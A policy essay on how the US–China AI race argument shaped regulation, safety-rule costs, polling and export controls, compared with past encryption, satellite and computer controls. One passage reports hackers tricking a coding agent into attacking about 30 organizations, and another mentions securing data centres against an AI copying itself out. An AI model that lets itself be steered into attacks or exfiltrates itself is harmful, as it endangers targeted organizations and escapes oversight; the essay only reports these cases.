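The argument seems to have worked better in Congress. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said his party wouldn't support any meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some policymakers favoured regulation until he mentioned China. Andreessen had an interest in saying this, but Samm Sacks, who dislikes describing AI as a race with China, made the same observation, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

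### The AI Action Plan and state laws

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the replies from Google and Anthropic, and argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

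The plan, released that July, called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. State laws were the main target because the federal government had passed so few of its own. Wu (2025) describes the federal government as taking a "limited, backseat role" while the states led.

Republicans in Congress had already tried to override the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, and an attempt to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill also failed. A president can't repeal a state law, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI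 laws in court. The order described state rules as a handicap in a race with adversaries.

Industry also fought individual state bills. California's legislature delayed a vote on AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, after companies lobbied against it in 2025. SOMO's *The United States*, a study of technology lobbying, reports that the companies used the argument about a race with China against this bill too.

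In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and left the problem to Congress (Ferguson 2026). The argument about competition with China has been more effective at preventing new federal rules than at removing state ones. One reason is that Congress can prevent a federal rule by doing nothing but needs a majority in both houses to override the states.

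### The order postponed in May 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026. Under the draft, companies could choose to give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported this. Trump called off the signing that day, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

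Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, had called Trump to object. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies both build advanced models, had also called. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make testing compulsory.

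Competition with China was probably not the only reason for the delay. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some sources said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Government departments had also been arguing about which of them would run the tests.

The postponement lasted 12 days. Trump signed a similar order on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). It cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The lobbying probably helped shorten the period, though officials might have shortened it anyway.

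The export order on Anthropic's models came ten days later, reportedly in part because of worries about China's access to them. Sacks had opposed voluntary testing in May, but he publicly defended this compulsory order. Within a month, competition with China had served as an argument both for leaving AI companies alone and for taking a product off the market.

### A study of how companies used the race

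*When the chips are down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and Liu, traces how the narrative of an AI race with China developed. Liu's article in Transformer, largely based on the paper, draws on newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, company filings and Chinese policy documents. Liu argues from examples, without counting how often companies mentioned China or comparing companies that did with companies that didn't.

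Some researchers date American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch".

The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts in the same period. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies might have won the contracts anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show that the China argument worked.

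The article also shows how easily companies used the idea of a race with China to support different policies. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter limits on chip sales, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Liu acknowledges that some of the people who invoke the race sincerely believe in it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), writing that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The claim is about those specific goals, not AI competition in general. China does want to lead in AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But the Chinese government had made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which the article describes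 as necessary for any serious state-led attempt.

Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Liu discloses that the foundation also supports the journalism centre where Liu works. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work, so it has an interest in discrediting an argument against safety rules. However, the article also lists the foundation's grantees CSET and RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

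### What safety rules would cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the race matters and estimates how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. His estimate covers laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find.

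He starts with the budgets of two nonprofits that do such tests, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million. He assumes that a large company would pay more, say $25 million. He expects a model of the next generation to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most

$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%.

People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% overall. He adds another 1% for the rules that advocates would ask for next, outside audits and location checks on chips. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China when he wrote, so it could train a model ten times as large. With training 2% more expensive, the ratio becomes

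10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Alexander also considers whether he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and whether there might be ten such rules. The same formula gives the results:

| Added cost of training | Size of the largest American model relative to the largest Chinese one |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 9.8 times |
| 10% | 9.1 times |
| 100% (ten rules at 10% each) | 5 times |

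He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, losing 2% of computing power shortens it by less than 1%, or about three to six days.

Safety rules are most vulnerable to the competition argument when they delay a release, because the company loses time no matter how much the tests cost. A 90-day wait before release is about 43% of the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models, and a 30-day wait is about 14%. These figures overstate the harm, because a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one. But they help explain why Sacks and others fought over the length of a voluntary review.

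Alexander thinks some other rules could hurt the US more than safety rules in its competition with China. Colorado's 2024 AI law requires institutions that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. A school or small business might give up on AI rather than comply, and he thinks China is strongest at putting AI to practical use.

Alexander then compares safety rules with chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about 2. Alexander accuses Sacks and others of inconsistency for citing the race with China to oppose safety rules while supporting those sales.

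Sacks has a possible answer, because to him winning means that the world runs on American technology, and chip exports are part of that. Officials who don't expect AGI soon also have less reason to worry about a rival's computing power. His position is therefore more coherent than Alexander allows, but "the race" is a poor guide to policy, since people who agree that America must win it can disagree about what winning means.

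### Unsafe systems as a security weakness

Safety rules might even help the United States compete. A data centre secure enough to stop an AI system from copying itself out is also harder for Chinese spies to break into. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander says no other American AI law is as strict on cybersecurity.

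He also argues that small rules now could prevent severe ones later. After an AI-assisted attack that hurt even a few people, governments might overreact, as they did with aviation after 11 September 2001. He thinks a law that halved the chance of such an attack for 1% of training costs would probably be worth it, though he doesn't claim that any existing law would do this.

The security case for safety rules is much stronger for some rules than for others. Protecting model weights and testing for hacking abilities have obvious security benefits. Publishing a safety policy helps security less directly, and a long wait before release could keep a useful defensive tool from American companies, as happened to security teams in June 2026. Someone who supports safety rules only for their security benefits would drop many of the rules.

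### Does mentioning China change support for rules?

The direct way to find out would be to ask two randomly chosen groups about the same safety rule and mention China to only one of them. No full-scale published experiment appears to have done this. The nearest is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by a research group then based at Oxford. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none:

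- An official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of more military spending on AI and one in favour of cooperating with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27%. The pro-competition article changed little.

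The experiment is weak evidence about safety rules because it included no questions about them. All participants, including those given no article, first read that analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people respond when nobody mentions China.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer experiment in seven countries, presented people with hypothetical policies whose features varied randomly. On average, participants preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones, but the experiment didn't vary whether a policy would help China.

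Ordinary polls have asked about the trade-off directly. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that warning, but doesn't give the percentages. A forced choice shows which goal people rank higher, but not whether the warning reduced support for the rules.

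Americans care about leading in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND didn't ask what they would give up for it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it important for the country to be the AI leader.

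Some of the polls most favourable to regulation came from groups that wanted it. The Future of Life Institute reported in May 2026 that 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release. A coalition of artists' organizations commissioned the survey behind Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. But independent polls also found support for regulation, so the race argument has probably succeeded in Washington more because of lobbyists and officials than because of voters.

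### Rules that hurt cheaper rivals

Critics also accuse the leading AI companies of using arguments about both safety and China to hold back competitors. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek give away models that cost far less to build, and chip controls make it harder for them to continue. In its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed banning Chinese models that it considered a security risk. Safety rules could burden smaller American companies, and in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would damage start-ups.

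Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted developers with annual revenue under $500 million from its main duties. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it doesn't address Chinese rivals. Anthropic openly wants to deny those rivals advanced chips, though it gives security reasons for this.

On Alexander's figures, $25 million of testing would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, so the same tests would cost more than four times as much as that run. A rule that hardly affects OpenAI could be prohibitive for a small developer unless the law exempts small developers or the government pays for the tests. But a cheap model can be dangerous too, so a wide exemption would leave out some of the models the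 rule was meant to cover.

Self-interest and sincere worry could both explain the companies' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the testing order that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed, and all four had commercial interests in the outcome. A fair test of a proposed rule is whether it would still make sense if its sponsor had no competitors.

### Talks with Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement put no limits on building AI. In spring 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI discussions, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. In May Trump said he had discussed guardrails with Xi. Ferguson, writing on 2 June, saw "little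 sign" of an arms control agreement. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still argued for averting a race.

Chinese officials and advisers have generally welcomed cooperation on safety while rejecting the idea of an AI race. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, called the race "an inaccurate narrative" at Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026 and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group. But Beijing has a reason to deny that it is racing, because the denial weakens the case for chip controls.

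The United States could use chip supply as leverage for a mutual slowdown only if Beijing wanted American chips, and in 2026 Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had. Newer chips might be more tempting, because Chinese companies are still short of computing power. Washington has also already given up some of this leverage, because its conditions on H200 sales covered supply, customers and tariffs but not the safety of Chinese models.

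A mutual slowdown would also need verification. Alexander notes that chip-tracking technology could help monitor a pause. But when Congress proposed location checks, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors. They might accept a system that applied equally to American chips and that both governments could inspect, rather than one run by the US government alone.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) sees a contradiction between calls for international help to "deliberately pace" AI development, which would require China's cooperation, and Anthropic's desire to deny China chips and its accusations that China steals technology. The two aims can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. However, Soviet leaders knew what they would get for signing, and nobody in Washington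 has publicly told Beijing which chip controls would end if it agreed to slow down.

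## How far the encryption record carries over to AI

The encryption record is a good guide to how limits on publishing AI models would fare, but a poor guide to limits on chips. Hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers, fall in between. The table compares all three with encryption software on six features that helped decide the earlier fight. Most entries are rough judgments.

| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | AI chips | Hosted models | Published weights |
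|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes | No | Only its answers | Yes |
| Suppliers | Hundreds | Very few | A handful | A growing number, many of them Chinese |
| Foreign substitutes | Many, mostly weaker | Scarce | A few months behind | The best are already foreign |
| Do allies join the controls? | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Do exporters want relief? | Nearly all | Nvidia does | Yes | Yes, but rival companies want limits |
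| Has anyone shown serious harm? | A little | Mostly indirect | Some, in hacking | Some, in tests |

### Chips

Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that only Nvidia's and AMD's chips mattered for training AI models. Huawei could become a third supplier, but it can't yet make enough chips, and allied governments restrict some of the machines it would need. Chips resemble encryption mainly in the pressure from exporters. Nvidia has lobbied for looser limits on chips, much as Microsoft did on encryption.

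Defeating the software that limits a chip is much easier than copying the chip. Nvidia's consumer chips can exchange data directly, but Nvidia disabled this feature in its driver software so that customers with large workloads would need its data-centre chips. In June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that restored the feature for one model. Anyone could then download the driver, including the Chinese companies that reportedly use such chips for AI. Export limits that depend on software inside a chip could fail in the same way.

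### Hosted models

The owner of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In this respect, hosted models are more like satellite navigation than encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Russia and China had military reasons to do so anyway, but Europe's decision shows that even allies will pay to avoid depending on a service Washington can cut off.

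After the June order, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. But few countries could build competing models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading ones. Allies that want a fallback will more likely download models with published weights, the best of which are Chinese.

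The evidence of harm is stronger for hosted models than it was for encryption. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In 1997, by contrast, the FBI could cite only 12 surveillance efforts that encryption had frustrated in a year. However, the hackers used mostly open-source tools, and the model sometimes produced false results that they had to check by hand. They also worked through ordinary commercial accounts, where a rule against foreign users is hard to enforce.

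### Published weights and the Chinese models

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and nobody can recall them once they are released. American export limits also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. How much that matters depends on how good the Chinese models are, and estimates made during 2026 put them two to eight months behind the leading American models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier (dig.watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked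 above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the site Arena's comparison of text models and cost 40% less (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026).

The most recent measurement is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took the day a model's weights became public and looked back to the first day that a proprietary model available to the public had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap was

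64 + 29 = 93 days.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap therefore depends heavily on when it is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, that model was about 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro appeared, though other open models may have narrowed the gap in between. Raschka's figures also show no steady trend, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. American companies may also have better unreleased models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

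Even six months behind, these models would be better substitutes than most foreign encryption was in 1996, and customers are using them. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said use of open-weight models had surged because the leading models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that American developers are also building products on Chinese models. These are anecdotes, but nothing similar happened with foreign encryption in the mid-1990s.

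An open-weight model can be a good substitute for the best closed models in office work but a poor one in hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24% but far behind the leading closed models. A government concerned mainly about hacking therefore has more reason to restrict the best models than general rankings suggest.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that nobody had substantiated the claim that limiting the release of weights protects national security. They pointed out that attackers can extract training data and copy a model's behaviour through its answers alone. The 2026 hacking tests supply some of the missing evidence of danger, but they don't show that limiting the release of American models' weights would reduce that danger while Moonshot publishes the weights of its own models.

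American companies are also divided over published weights, whereas they mostly agreed about encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 Washington was said to be considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected, and two days later so did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite that week. Software companies in the 1990s had little to gain from encryption controls, but a closed-model company could gain customers if the government restricted free alternatives.

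### Distillation

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly by distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)).

A project can need very little material. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to build competing models, but a company would struggle to notice 5,000 questions among its ordinary traffic.

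A model trained by distillation can't do everything the original model can, and its developer still needs advanced chips. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side published figures that would settle the disagreement.

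The encryption fights had no close equivalent to distillation. A foreign programmer with a published algorithm could write a strong product without using an American one, but a developer who relies on distillation needs continued access to the teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Controls on access to hosted models might slow the development of foreign substitutes, which encryption controls could not do. But they would have to stop the copying without locking out ordinary foreign customers, and the June order failed even to separate foreigners from Americans.

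### Commercial satellites

The satellite case shows how a scandal can reverse a relaxation of export controls. The United States had treated commercial satellites as munitions since 1976, then moved them to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before insuring more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included experts from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes, but no American officials. Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the satellite's export licence didn't cover information about the rocket. The US government heavily fined both manufacturers, fearing that they had helped China's missile programme.

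In 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999. The violations had mainly concerned the rocket, but several congressional officials blamed the looser satellite rules. A French company soon began advertising satellites that were not subject to American controls because they contained no American parts.

The industry blamed the rules for a collapse in its sales. Marion Blakey, who ran the Aerospace Industries Association, gave Congress the figures that SatNews (2009) reported. An article in Breaking Defense cited a similar estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that later published Hoffner's sceptical account. The estimates don't measure the same market:

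| Estimate | What it measures | American share before | American share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Industries Association | Satellite exports | About 70% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
| Air Force study of 2007 | Satellite manufacturing | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | – | 69% in 2013 |

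The last row weakens the industry's case, because satellites were still regulated as munitions in 2013. Hoffner adds that the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s cut demand. The industry also recorded a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale, so some of the "before" figures came from satellites ordered under the old munitions rules. By 2013 the French satellites had disappeared from the market. The State Department found that the best-selling model had contained American parts all along.

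Companies probably still lost some sales. In the 2007 study, they estimated their losses from licensing problems at $2.35 billion from 2003 to 2006, about 1% of American space revenue. The association later claimed $20.8 billion in losses for 1999 to 2009, according to *AIA: U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. Both figures came from people who wanted the rules changed.

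In a law for fiscal year 2013, Congress allowed spacecraft to move back to the Commerce list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved those that no longer needed munitions controls, and the main changes took effect that November. The ban on sales to China stayed, which Hoffner thinks made the relaxation politically possible, along with shrinking defence budgets and a growing commercial market. Encryption exporters had done better in 2000, when they gained private customers in China too.

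### High-performance computers

Export limits on powerful computers, set in millions of theoretical operations per second, rose mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. In 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers. The number of export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Manufacturers took over much of the screening of buyers, and GAO found their reports to the government incomplete.

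In August 2000 President Clinton set the export-control limit for countries such as Russia and China at 28,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It later rose to 85,000, and in January 2002 President Bush raised it to 190,000, almost seven times the level 17 months earlier. In December 2003, after a change to the international Wassenaar list, the Bureau of Industry and Security freed computers up to that speed from licensing for all but embargoed and sanctioned destinations (*High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). A single A100 chip now performs over 3,000 times as many operations a second as a computer at that limit, though the operations are simpler and the measures aren't strictly comparable.

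Foreign competition doesn't explain these increases well. In 1998 GAO found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in the tier of countries that included Russia and China. It also disputed a Stanford study that officials had relied on when they raised the limits. IT World Canada reported that in 2002 the Bush administration argued other countries would supply the machines if America didn't. But the machines it expected to flood the market mostly used processors from Intel, an American company. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) concluded that the official report hadn't adequately justified the increase.

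A better argument for giving up the old limits came from GAO, which found in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because countries could link weaker computers together to get the power they wanted. It also called MTOPS "outdated and invalid" as a measure (GAO). Linked chips weaken today's limits in the same way, but Commerce has responded differently, with a November 2026 rule that counts the total computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

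### Five predictions

All three older controls loosened, but for different reasons and for different buyers. That history and the AI record since 2022 support five predictions, which have time limits so that they can be tested.

| Prediction | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A limit on publishing model weights would soon loosen | Foreign weights of similar quality are selling | Officials enforce a limit for three years while Chinese weights stay within six months of the best American models |
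| 2. Chip limits last, but bend to exporters | China can't make enough good chips | Commerce abolishes the limits while Chinese chips are scarce, or gives exporters no relief for three years |
| 3. A scandal involving China tightens controls faster than technical evidence does | The scandal involves a prominent American company | A similar scandal leads to no tighter rules within a year |
| 4. Agencies that lose one power obtain another | They still see a threat, and companies need their goodwill | Commerce loses its power over hosted models and the government finds no replacement within two years |
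| 5. Partners who supply a security argument don't control its use | Officials can change the terms later | Officials add a safety condition to chip licences at advocates' request, and the next administration keeps it |

Only encryption has really tested the first prediction. The 2025 diffusion rule exempted published weights, and the government never enforced the rule's control on unpublished weights. Restrictions on Americans' use of Chinese models would be a different kind of measure, since the United States never limited which foreign encryption its citizens could use. The government also loosened its limits on computers before foreign substitutes sold, so foreign competition may be sufficient but not necessary to loosen a control.

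Chip limits have lasted more than four years, though exporters won relief in July 2025 and January 2026. The satellite controls lasted 15 years after 1999, and the relief that satellite makers won excluded China. Nvidia's relief covers sales to China, which makes it easier to attack, and officials are still fighting over it. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in November.

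The third prediction rests on two episodes, and the satellite one is clearer. The other began in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, the company under investigation over chip smuggling. Commerce issued its rule on remote access within days. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign of the affair's influence but also "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Estimates of large-scale smuggling had been public since 2025, yet the government still loosened the limits in January.

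The best evidence for the fourth is what the government kept or gained in exchange: technical reviews of encryption after 2000, and early access to Anthropic's models after June 2026. The NSA's reported covert work on encryption standards may also be evidence. Computers are a partial exception, because the government handed much of its screening to manufacturers and gained little control in return.

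The fifth has the most support from AI policy so far. Safety advocates helped build the case for chip controls. The administration then relaxed those controls in return for tariff revenue, and companies cited China to argue against safety rules. The encryption exemption in the 1994 wiretap law shows why the condition matters. Officials had little room to reinterpret the exemption, and it has lasted.

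### Weaknesses of the method

The three older cases aren't independent, because they involved the same country, many of the same laws and, in the 1990s, the same administration. All three ended with looser controls, but limits on nuclear and missile technology have lasted for decades, and including them would make loosening look much less typical. Those lasting limits fit the comparison of features, since the technologies are hard to copy, plainly dangerous and controlled by many governments, but nobody chose them in advance to test that comparison.

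Hindsight is also a problem, because the features that mattered are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. In 1996, someone could reasonably have predicted that the encryption controls would last because American companies had a large share of the software market.

People with a stake in the outcome have also chosen many of the comparisons. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, civil-liberties groups cite the court victories over source code, and satellite makers compared the best years before 1999 with the worst years after it. Using encryption as the main precedent also favours those who expect controls to fail. The predictions' time limits of two or three years are guesses based on how slowly policy moved in the 1990s, and they may be far too long, given that the June order lasted 18 days.
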